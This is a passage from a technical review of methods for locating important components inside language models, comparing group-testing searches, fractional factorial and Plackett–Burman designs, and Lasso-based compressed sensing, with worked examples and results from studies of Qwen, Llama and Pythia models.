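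The overall recall was 66 percent, but it differed greatly with the direction of the effect. Across the two tasks, MechaRule found 766 of the 972 strong coordinates whose ablation turned successes into failures (79 percent), including all 121 in the top tier. It found only 25 of the 226 whose ablation turned failures into successes (11 percent), and all four of the top-tier coordinates it missed were in this group.

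Sovrano and colleagues report that group effects can be weak in the second direction even where single ablations have a clear effect. Ablating the 475 coordinates in layer 4 makes Qwen2-7B fail nearly all the problems it normally solves, so the same ablation is unlikely to correct its mistakes. Even if ablating one of the 475 alone would correct 30 percent of the mistakes, the damage from ablating the dominant coordinate could hide that benefit. This is the cancellation problem from the theory of group testing, and it seems likely to affect any search for ablations that improve a model.

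The wrong-to-right searches therefore used few tests partly because they failed, discarding large groups early. The five right-to-wrong comparisons used on average about 4.3 percent of the tests needed to check every component individually, which is still a more than twentyfold reduction.

### The shortlist and the error guarantee

Sovrano and colleagues measured recall only among the shortlisted coordinates, so any that EAP-IG had excluded would not count as misses. For Qwen2-1.5B, the shortlist contained every MLP output coordinate. According to Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, the model has 28 layers with a width of 1,536, which gives 43,008 coordinates, exactly the number on the shortlist. Qwen2-7B has 100,352, so the default limit of 100,000 on the whole EAP-IG list must have excluded at least 352 of them.

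A shorter list would have been risky. When Sovrano and colleagues cut the limit to 25,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, the number of coordinates with a learned rule fell from 37 to 24. In Qwen2-7B, none of EAP-IG's 50 top-ranked coordinates were in layers 3 and 4, which contained 42 of the 50 coordinates with the largest measured effects. The shortlist also leaves out attention heads and the individual neurons inside each MLP block, so the recall figures do not cover them.

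MechaRule also lacks a strict guarantee against discarding strong coordinates by chance. The search provably reaches every strong coordinate with a chosen probability if every group containing one is itself strong and the error probabilities of all possible tests add up to no more than a fixed limit. The experiments instead allowed each test a 5 percent chance of error, because keeping the total within the limit made the confidence bounds too loose to discard many groups.

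A rough calculation shows that this problem is severe. Splitting 1,536 coordinates down to single ones creates 3,071 possible groups. If they share a 5 percent budget equally, the search can discard a group only if none of the 64 answers in either set flips. If the budget has to cover all 28 layers, even zero flips gives a bound of 0.21, so the search cannot discard anything. More prompts would tighten the bounds, but every test would take more computation. The extra prompts also would not help the wrong-to-right searches if the groups there really have weak effects.

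### What a flipped answer shows

When ablating a coordinate turns right answers wrong, that is evidence that the coordinate is necessary for those answers, but not that it is sufficient. The coordinate may not even carry information about the problem.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how a model can need neurons that carry no information about which city is correct. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so the model seemed to need a nearly constant signal from them.

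MechaRule avoids this problem by inserting averages instead of zeros, but its results are still sensitive to the replacement. Sovrano and colleagues repeated the Qwen2-7B arithmetic search, replacing each coordinate's activation with the observed value closest to its average. The number of coordinates with a learned rule dropped from 135 to 50, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change in method.

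The timing of the ablation also matters. In another task, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sovrano and colleagues found nothing reliable when they ablated coordinates only while the model wrote its answer. When they also ablated them while the model read the prompt, they found 29 coordinates with rules in Qwen2-7B.

### Effects that disappear when a group is split

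Comparing MechaRule with exhaustive ablation cannot reveal components that matter only in combination, because the exhaustive search also tests coordinates one at a time. Other experiments have found such combinations.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, took a set of four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and ablated every subset of it. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 17.9 for the intact model, at most 24.9 with any three of the neurons ablated, and about 1.6 million with all four ablated. If a search counts a group as positive only when ablating it raises perplexity tenfold, the threshold Qin and colleagues used, it will probably miss these neurons. Splitting a large group in half at random puts all four in the same half only one time in eight. Otherwise both halves test negative and the search ends without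 finding the neurons. A much lower threshold would be impractical because ablating any one of the four raises perplexity by only 1 to 3 percent.

Milder versions of the same problem may be common. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Paris because the Eiffel Tower is in France. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the first step made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three small models. Of the 28 cases in which the full group changed the preferred answer, 20 needed at least two neurons. In those 20 cases, no single neuron would test positive in a search that counts only changed answers.

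The underlying scores were much more predictable. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold Yavuz set. This suggests that many of the failures would come from reducing the score to yes or no, and that a search could avoid them by keeping the size of each effect.

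That would not help if the components back each other up. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favor words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the next word stay the same and grows as they change. Removing the six neurons from the intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99. To see how the six work together, they then disabled nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers and tested every subset:

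| Neurons removed from the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the strongest and one partner | 0.65 |
| those two and one more | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

The six neurons are in six different layers. MechaRule searches each layer separately, so a similar search among neurons would never ablate two of them together and would probably miss all six. Some groups have less redundancy. Shilov and colleagues found another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, where removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A splitting search should find that neuron easily.

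Qin and colleagues build a group up instead of splitting one. They rank neurons by how much their activations change when noise is added to the input, then ablate the top one, the top two and so on until the model collapses. Neurons stay in the group once added, so joint effects remain visible, but the method depends on the ranking putting the right neurons near the top.

Bisection can speed this up by testing the top half of the ranking and then moving the cutoff up or down depending on the result, but it is valid only if adding more components to the group never undoes a change in the prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that this condition fails on 11 to 28 percent of predictions, because removing the highest-ranked components changes what the lower-ranked ones compute. Bisection then returns groups that are larger than necessary. This error is easy to overlook because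 the median group size still looks correct.

### Very small and very large groups

Splitting a group down to single components also assumes that the effect of one component is large enough to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that the effects of single MLP neurons were too small to measure in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ablating one neuron changed the model's loss by a median of 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding error alone could cause. Mishra also ranked single neurons and groups of neurons by their effects, separately on each half of the prompts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

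Mishra also compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. All 50 sums were negative, which would mean that ablation helps the model, but ablating the whole group hurt it in 90 percent of cases. Mishra attributes the disagreement to cancellation between neurons. Rounding error could be another cause, because summing a hundred effects that are too small to measure also sums any consistent bias in them. Either way, a search that splits such groups down to single neurons would end with effects it couldn't distinguish from noise. MechaRule's coordinates are easier to measure, probably because each one combines thousands of neurons.

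At the other extreme, ablating a very large group does not necessarily break the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied Pythia-2.8B's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Ablating 443 attention heads that the paper identified as working together destroyed 97.1 percent of this ability. Those heads were 43 percent of the model's 1,024, but ablating the same number chosen from the rest of the model destroyed only 2.9 percent.

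This is encouraging for group testing, but it covers only one ability in one model, and other researchers have been more cautious. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a screen that zeroed 32 attention heads at a time, followed by a second that zeroed 8 at a time, added to limit the side effects of ablating so many heads at once. The second screen used 1,024 tests, compared with 256 for the first.

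## What can fractional factorial designs measure, and what do they confuse?

Factorial designs, which statisticians developed for agricultural and industrial experiments, change about half of the components in every run and estimate each component's effect by comparing averages. Unlike yes-or-no group tests, they use the size of every score, so they can detect some of the backups and cancellations that those tests miss. However, they disrupt the model much more and require stronger assumptions about how effects combine.

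### Changing many components at once

A full two-level factorial design tests every combination of settings, with each component either intact or ablated, so d components take 2^d runs. A component's main effect is the average score with it intact minus the average with it ablated. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, define the interaction of A and B as half the difference between A's effect at one setting of B and its effect at the other. The halving puts interactions on the same scale as main effects. For the backup pair, this definition gives 2, half the value from the earlier formula.

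Every run in a factorial design contributes to every estimate, whereas ablating one component at a time estimates each effect from the difference between just two scores, one intact and one ablated. For 11 components, the one-at-a-time approach takes 12 runs, one intact and 11 with a single component ablated. If the scores have independent errors with variance σ², each estimated effect has variance 2σ².

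Robin Plackett and Peter Burman found a better way to use the same 12 runs. They worked out their designs during the Second World War, when the development of an anti-aircraft fuse involved many variables, according to *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992). Each component is ablated in six runs and intact in the other six, and within each set of six, every other component is ablated three times. We estimate a component's effect by subtracting one set's average score from the other's, as *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) sets out, and the other components' main effects cancel. The estimate's variance is σ²/6 + σ²/6 = σ²/3, one sixth of the variance from single ablations. Single ablations would need 72 runs to be equally precise.

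This gain depends on errors that vary from run to run, and a language model tested on fixed prompts has almost none. Woods and Lewis note that statistical significance is not an issue in experiments on deterministic computer models. The prompts may still not be typical, and averaging over masks doesn't help determine whether they are if every mask runs on the same 64 pairs.

A better reason to use a factorial design on a language model is that it measures each component's effect across many states of the others. A full factorial therefore detects both members of the backup pair, which single ablations miss, with main effects of 3 and 2. It also detects the cancelling pair, with main effects of 2 and −2.

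### Four components in eight runs

A full factorial in four components takes 16 runs, and a half fraction keeps eight of them. If + means ablated and − means intact, the eight runs cover every combination of A, B and C, and the sign of D is the product of their signs. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment with this design, in which the four factors were temperature and three concentrations.

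In the invented scores below, A and B are the backup pair, ablating C costs 2, and D does nothing.

| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | 10 |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | 9 |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | 10 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | 5 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 8 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 7 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 8 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 3 |

A is intact in runs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and ablated in the rest:

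main effect of A = (10 + 10 + 8 + 8)/4 − (9 + 5 + 7 + 3)/4 = 9 − 6 = 3

The same arithmetic gives 2 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. All four estimates are correct, even though half the combinations are missing.

For the interaction of A and B, we compare the runs in which their signs differ with the runs in which they match:

(9 + 10 + 7 + 8)/4 − (10 + 5 + 8 + 3)/4 = 8.5 − 6.5 = 2

This is also correct, but C and D match in exactly the same four runs as A and B. The calculation for C and D uses the same scores in the same way and also gives 2. An experimenter who didn't know how the scores arose could tell that some pair interacts, but not which one. The two interactions are aliases, and the full list for this design is:

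- A = BCD, B = ACD, C = ABD, D = ABC
- AB = CD, AC = BD, AD = BC
- ABCD = the overall average

*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, gives a quick way to derive such a list. Multiplying any column of signs by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D therefore gives I = ABCD, and multiplying that by A gives A = BCD. Each estimate is the sum of an effect and its alias. D's estimate of 0 means D and the three-way interaction ABC add up to zero, which could also happen if both were large and had opposite signs.

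### Resolution and follow-up runs

Statisticians grade these designs by resolution, which is the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I. In a resolution III design, at least one main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction. In resolution IV, no main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction, but some two-way interactions are aliased with each other. In resolution V, main effects and two-way interactions are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors. The eight-run design above has resolution IV.

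Resolution III designs are risky when components back each other up. Suppose we test the backup pair, A and B, and an irrelevant component C in four runs, with C = AB. The runs ablate C alone, A alone, B alone and all three, and the scores are 10, 9, 10 and 5. C's estimated effect is (9 + 10)/2 − (10 + 5)/2 = 2, which is over the threshold. But C does nothing, and the whole estimate comes from the interaction between A and B.

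A second set of runs, with intact and ablated swapped in all four masks, reveals the mistake. The scores are 5, 10, 9 and 10, and C's estimate is now −2. The average of the two estimates is 0, which is C's true effect, and half the difference between them is 2, which is the interaction. Woods and Lewis call the combined design a foldover. It doubles the number of runs and separates every main effect from two-way interactions.

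The full follow-up to the eight-run design is the other half fraction, D = −ABC. There, the comparison that gave AB + CD gives AB − CD. With the invented scores, the sum and the difference are both 2, so AB is 2 and CD is 0. Two well-chosen runs would also be enough. Runs 1 and 4 already give the scores with neither A nor B ablated and with both ablated. Ablating A alone and B alone gives the missing scores, 9 and 10, and shows that A and B account for the whole interaction.

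Plackett–Burman designs spread each interaction's bias over more main effects, in smaller amounts. In the 12-run version, each two-way interaction biases the estimates for the nine components outside it, with a weight of 1/3 or −1/3. The backup pair's interaction of 2 would shift nine other estimates by about 0.67. That is below the threshold, but each estimate can be biased by 45 interactions, and several moderate ones could together cause a false alarm or hide a real effect. An ordinary fraction for 11 components needs 16 runs. Woods and Lewis note that an interaction in such a design biases at most one main effect, but at full strength.

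Partial aliasing makes it possible to recover interactions. Box and Bisgaard note that for any three of the 11 columns, the 12 runs contain all eight combinations of settings, four of them twice. If only three components matter, the experimenter can ignore the others and study all the interactions among those three without another run. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008) reports that the same runs are also enough to estimate four main effects and all six of their two-way interactions.

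### The assumptions behind screening

Experimenters who read an aliased estimate as a main effect must assume something about which effects are likely to be large. Woods and Lewis describe three such assumptions. Sparsity means only a small share of the variables matter. Hierarchy means main effects and two-way interactions tend to be larger than higher-order interactions. Strong heredity means important interactions occur only among variables that have large main effects, so a screen for main effects will find every variable worth following up.

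Woods and Lewis find substantial support for hierarchy in physical experiments, but report that industrial experiments cast doubt on heredity. Suppose, for example, that ablating either of two components lowers the score from 10 to 7, but ablating both brings it back to 10. The average score is then 8.5 whether a given component is intact or ablated, so both main effects are zero even though the components interact, which violates heredity. A factorial screen for main effects would miss the pair, although single ablations would find it.

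Redundancy can break hierarchy too. Qin and colleagues found four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B whose ablation does little damage unless all four are ablated together. Suppose ablating all four has effect J and ablating any smaller subset has no effect. In a full factorial, each main effect is J/8, because only one eighth of the runs that ablate a given neuron also ablate the other three. Each two-way, three-way and four-way interaction is also J/8, so low-order effects do not dominate. The half fraction with D = ABC includes the run that ablates all four, and it estimates each main effect as J/4. The other half fraction omits that run and estimates each main effect as zero.

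### Too many components for separate estimates

A design that estimates every main effect separately needs at least one more run than there are components, because the overall average must also be estimated. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the smallest Plackett–Burman design has 148 runs, since the number of runs must be a multiple of four. Testing each head separately would take about as many runs, but the results would reflect the influence of backups far less. Estimating all two-way interactions separately as well would take more than 10,000 runs.

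With a million features, the smallest Plackett–Burman design has 1,000,004 runs, or about 64 million forward passes on 64 prompt pairs. Testing each feature separately would take no more runs. If errors were independent, the design's estimates would have about 1/500,000 the variance of those from single ablations, which is far more precision than a screen needs. Both ways of reducing the number of runs give up separate estimates for each feature.

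A supersaturated design has too few runs for its number of main effects, so the main effects are partial aliases of one another. Woods and Lewis build a small example from the 12-run Plackett–Burman design by keeping only the six runs with component 11 intact. This leaves ten components in six runs, and every pair of columns has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3. A component with an effect of 3 therefore shifts each of the other nine estimates up or down by 1. Statisticians have disagreed about whether to use these designs, but Woods and Lewis cite evidence that the designs work when only a few variables matter and have large effects.

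Correlation of this kind is unavoidable. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, use a known lower limit on it: with p components and n runs, some pair must have a correlation of at least

√((p − n) / (n(p − 1)))

For a million features and 1,000 runs, this is 0.032, about the typical correlation in a random design of that size. Suppose 20 features each lower the score by e, their effects add up, and there is no other error. An irrelevant feature picks up about 0.032e from each of the 20, with random signs, which typically adds up to a false effect of 0.14e. The largest false effect among a million features would be about 0.7e, so the 20 features would just about stand out. But if one of them had only half the effect of the others, about 400 irrelevant features would look at least as strong. Checking 400 features separately takes little compute,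 so a thousand runs might be a reasonable first screen under these favorable assumptions. Sparse regression, which fits all the effects jointly, can do better.

Han and colleagues reduce the number of runs further by doing the experiment in rounds. In one simulation with 80 factors, of which five mattered, the first 40 runs identified two of the five and ruled out 64 others. Seven more runs identified another two, and the last two runs found the fifth. The total was 49 runs, versus 81 for testing each factor separately. Their scoring assumes a linear model, and it failed when they tried it on a response that came mainly from interactions.

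### Screening whole groups

The other option is to treat a group of components as a single factor and ablate or keep all its members together. In the classical two-stage version, the first experiment estimates the main effect of each group, and the second tests the individual components in groups with large effects. If 20 features in a million drive the behavior, groups of 224 are again about the right size. A Plackett–Burman design for the 4,465 groups takes 4,468 runs, and a second one for the remaining features, of which there are up to 4,480, takes 4,484. The total of 8,952 runs is almost the same as for Dorfman's scheme.

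Classical group screening assumes that all important effects have the same sign, so they cannot cancel within a group. Language models violate this assumption. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews cases in which removing a head improves performance, including GPT-2 heads that suppress the right name in the name-completion task. Woods and Lewis consider the risk of cancellation modest when few variables matter. With 20 important features spread over 4,465 groups, the chance that at least two share a group is about 4 percent.

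Experimenters can use much larger groups if they reshuffle them. Iterated fractional factorial designs assign the variables to a few groups at random, estimate the group effects and repeat with a new random assignment. The experimenter then selects the variables that are repeatedly in active groups. With 64 groups, 20 features that drive the behavior would make about 17 groups active, so an irrelevant feature has a 27 percent chance of being in one. After 11 rounds of 128 runs each, fewer than one irrelevant feature in a million would have been in an active group every time. This assumes that every group estimate is correct, which is optimistic when each group has more than 15,000 members.

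Sequential bifurcation is the most economical of these methods. It splits groups in half like binary splitting, but it uses the size of each effect and gets the second half by subtraction. In this example, feature 3 costs 2 and feature 6 costs 3:

| Run | Features ablated | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 5 | the eight cost 5 together |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 8 | 1 to 4 cost 2, so 5 to 8 cost 3 |
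| 4 | 1 and 2 | 10 | 1 and 2 cost 0, so 3 and 4 cost 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 costs 2, so 4 costs 0 |
| 6 | 5 and 6 | 7 | 5 and 6 cost 3, so 7 and 8 cost 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 costs 0, so 6 costs 3 |

Each split takes one run. Finding 20 features in a million takes at most 333 runs. This is slightly below the counting bound of 338 for yes-or-no tests, but that bound does not apply to tests that return a size.

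The subtraction is valid only if effects are additive, and the search works only if they also have the same sign. If features 3 and 6 were the backup pair instead, the search would attribute the missing damage to whichever half it had not tested and eventually select feature 8, as binary splitting did. Woods and Lewis describe a safeguard that pairs every run with its mirror image, which keeps two-way interactions from biasing the group effects. In a language model, the mirror image of a run that ablates one feature is a run that ablates all the others.

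### Two experiments on AI systems in 2026

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a fractional factorial design for a different purpose: to test five changes to the recipe for a small language model. The changes were an attention gate (G), the Muon optimizer (M), extra normalization (S), mixture-of-experts layers (E) and a hybrid that replaces most attention layers (H). Testing every combination would have required training 32 versions. Sengupta trained 16, chosen so that I = GMSEH, which gives resolution V, and repeated each with a second random seed.

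Expert layers reduced the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 0.098. Muon reduced it by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalization by 0.019. Adding the gate alone to the basic model lowered the loss by 0.019, so a one-at-a-time experiment would have led researchers to keep it. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the loss by 0.002.

The estimated interaction between the gate and Muon was +0.012, which would mean that each makes the other less useful. This estimate also includes SEH, the three-way interaction of the other changes. The second seed showed that the estimate was well above the noise, but as Sengupta points out, repeating the runs cannot separate the aliases.

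In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same eight-run design as the worked example. They gave a coding agent up to four aids for writing simulator input files: document retrieval (R), a check that stops it from finishing with invalid files (S), a validator it can call at any time (X) and a memory sheet (M). They rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it could not detect two aids that help only when used together.

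The score measures similarity to a reference file on a scale from 0 to 1. The four versions with retrieval averaged 0.880 and the four without it averaged 0.917, so retrieval's main effect was −0.037. The other three main effects were within about 0.011 of zero. The interaction of R and S, which is an alias of XM, was −0.010 when calculated from the same averages, about as large as those three main effects. When Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different simulator and score, the final check had by far the largest effect, at +0.168.

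The factors in both experiments are design choices. Sengupta trained a new model for each combination, and Ho and colleagues changed the tools and instructions around a fixed model. Neither ablated anything inside a trained model, and there seems to be no published fractional factorial experiment on a language model's heads, neurons or features. In the nearest example, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) ablated one attention head and one MLP block in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separately and together, which amounts to a full factorial in only two components. It found a sizeable interaction for each of three inputs but no rule that predicts the interaction's sign.

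### Half the model at a time

The main obstacle to using these designs on model internals is probably the number of components that each run ablates:

| Design for a million features | Runs | Forward passes on 64 pairs | Features ablated per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Burman | 1,000,004 | 64 million | half |
| Two-stage group screening | 8,952 | 572,928 | half in the first stage |
| Iterated, 64 groups | 1,408 | 90,112 | half |
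| Supersaturated | 1,000 | 64,000 | half |
| Sequential bifurcation | at most 333 | 21,312 | from all of them down to one |

Balance makes the estimates precise, but few models are likely to keep working with half their components gone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that removing early heads causes failures to cascade through later ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that ablating randomly chosen heads significantly reduced the performance of Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Pythia-2.8B could still continue repeated sequences after losing 43 percent of its heads, but that experiment spared the heads it relied on for the task. A balanced design cannot spare those heads, because the experimenter does not yet know which they are.

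The design can fail even if removing irrelevant features does no harm. Suppose the score falls to its minimum once any five of the 20 relevant features are missing. A run that ablates a random half of the dictionary removes ten of them on average, and at least five 99.4 percent of the time. Nearly every run would return the same score, so nearly every comparison between averages would give zero.

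Ablating a smaller share q of the components avoids this but makes the estimates less precise. In a random design with n runs and independent errors, the variance of each estimated effect is about σ²/(nq(1 − q)). Reducing q from 50 to 5 percent therefore requires about five times as many runs for the same precision, which is feasible. The smaller share also changes what the experiment measures. With B ablated in only 5 percent of runs, A's main effect in the backup pair is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, and B's is 0.2. Both are below the threshold again, almost as low as in the single ablations.

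## Can random ablations and sparse regression replace one-at-a-time tests?

Ablating only a small share of the components in each run reduces precision, but experimenters can recover some of it by fitting all the effects jointly and assuming that most are zero. This approach comes from compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique for reconstructing a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a few combined measurements.

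### Fitting all the effects at once

The experimenter draws M random masks and records the model's score under each. Let Φ be a table with a row for each mask and a column for each component, containing 1 where the mask ablates the component and 0 elsewhere. If the effects add up,

y = β₀ + Φx + noise

Here y is the list of scores, β₀ is the intact model's score, and x lists the change in score from ablating each component. The noise term includes any interactions between components.

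With fewer masks than components, as in a supersaturated design, infinitely many lists x fit the scores equally well. The Lasso, a standard regression method, resolves this by finding the x that minimizes

(1/2M) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Φᵢx)² + λ × Σⱼ |xⱼ|

The first term measures how badly x predicts the scores, and the second adds up the sizes of all the effects. Because every nonzero effect adds to the total, most estimates are exactly zero. A larger λ sets more estimates to zero and shrinks the rest.

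Suppose a model has six heads, ablating head 1 costs 2, ablating head 2 costs 3, and the others do nothing. The intact score is 10. Four masks, each ablating three heads, give these scores:

| Mask | Heads ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 10 |

The true effects fit all four scores exactly, and their sizes add up to 5. The scores would also fit exactly if removing head 1 lowered the score by 3, removing head 2 lowered it by 2, removing head 6 lowered it by 1, and removing head 5 raised it by 1. Those sizes add up to 7. The true effects have the smallest total of any exact fit, so the Lasso finds them when λ is close to zero.

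However, four masks are not enough to identify every pair. If heads 1 and 6 each lower the score by 2 when ablated, all four scores are 8, because every mask ablates exactly one of them. Heads 2 and 5 would produce the same scores with the same total effect, and so would heads 3 and 4. A fifth mask that ablates heads 1 and 6 together shows whether they are the right pair, because the score falls to 6 if they are and stays at 10 if either of the other pairs is.

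### How many masks are enough?

The guarantee behind compressed sensing rules out this kind of ambiguity. It requires that in any pattern of effects that would leave every score unchanged, every set of k components accounts for less than half of the pattern's total size. One such pattern is +1 for heads 1 and 6 and −1 for heads 2 and 5. Two of these heads account for exactly half, so the guarantee fails for k = 2.

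*Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) proves that enough random masks are very likely to satisfy a slightly stronger version of this condition, which also tolerates noise. For k effects among N components, C × k × ln(N/k) masks are enough, where C is a constant. For 20 features among a million, k × ln(N/k) is 216. A constant of about 2 is enough for ideal random designs without noise, which gives about 430 masks, or 28,000 forward passes on 64 prompt pairs. Binary splitting needs fewer tests (at most 351), but these masks can all run at once.

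With noise, the smallest effect determines the cost. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, prove that no method can reliably identify every component that matters unless

M > (ln(N − k + 1) − 1) / (½ ln(1 + b²))

If each random mask ablates a share q of the components, b² is approximately q(1 − q)e²/σ², where e is the smallest effect and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When b is small, halving the smallest effect quadruples the number of masks. In the million-feature example with q = 2 percent, the bound is about 160 masks if the smallest effect is 3σ and about 1,300 if it is σ.

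Sparse regression on random ablations assumes that the effects of ablating different components add up. The theory allows for noise unrelated to which components are ablated, but interactions between components do depend on which ones are ablated, so they can systematically distort the estimates.

### Searching for task-specific heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the Lasso to look for attention heads that particular skills depend on in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They tested three Llama and three Qwen models with up to 1,920 heads. For mathematics, they zeroed the heads in each mask and measured accuracy on 100 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They then ablated the five heads with the most negative coefficients and measured accuracy on the full benchmark.

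The study compared two kinds of masks. Purely random masks ablate each head with a fixed probability, so some heads are ablated in many masks and others in none. Balanced masks ablate every head about equally often. The difference matters a lot when there are few masks. With 100 masks and a 1 percent chance of ablation, a purely random design would never ablate about 375 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, while a balanced design would ablate each one about once.

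The table shows the results with balanced masks. Drops are in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Drop after ablating five heads | Masks | Share ablated per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 100 | 2 percent |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 200 | 1 percent |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 200 | 1 percent |
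| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 100 | 5 percent |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 100 | 2 percent |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 200 | 2 percent |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6 points, while replacing the five selected heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered it by 36 points. Ablating the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so they seem to matter for more than one dataset. However, they are not sufficient for the skill, since the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others.

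The Llama-3.1-8B experiments also compared the Lasso with two exhaustive searches. One ablates each of the 1,024 heads separately and takes the five with the largest effects. The other, a greedy search, removes the head whose ablation does the most damage, retests the rest, and repeats until it has removed five, which takes about 5,120 evaluations. The numbers below are drops in percentage points, with the number of evaluations in parentheses.

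| Task | Greedy (5,120) | Single ablations (1,024) | Purely random masks | Balanced masks, one run | Balanced masks, average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) | 40.6 |
| Python programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) | 18.3 |

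The main result comes from a single run, in which ablating the components found with 100 balanced masks hurt GSM8K performance as much as ablating those found with 1,024 single ablations. On all four tasks, the balanced-mask run used in this comparison did better than the average over seeds. On average, balanced masks beat single ablations only on swearing. Using more masks increased the average drop on GSM8K, to 44.1 points with 200 masks and 52.4 with 300. Balanced masks did at least as well as purely random ones on every task with no more evaluations, though each of these comparisons is also a single run.

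The count of 100 evaluations also leaves out tuning. For each model and task, Bair and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one whose top five heads, when ablated, reduced performance most on the sample problems. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at shares of 1, 2 and 5 percent. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 single ablations the method is meant to replace. Reusing the first 100 and 200 masks from each set of 300 for the smaller runs would cut this to 900. An experimenter who already knows a good setting can skip most of these evaluations, but the best settings differed between models and tasks.

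### Why a large drop can come from an incomplete list

Bair and colleagues also checked how many of the top heads from single ablations their method recovered on GSM8K:

| Masks | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

With 300 masks, the method still missed more than seven of the top ten heads on average. Ablating the heads it selects can still lower accuracy a lot because the heads' effects are so unequal. Ablating just two, L15H13 (layer 15, head 13) and L16H21, lowers accuracy by 35 points, most of the average drop from ablating all five. Earlier researchers had linked both heads to arithmetic and found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. In the published comparison, the top-five lists from single ablations, purely random masks and balanced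 masks all include these two heads and L13H18. The other two heads differ from list to list.

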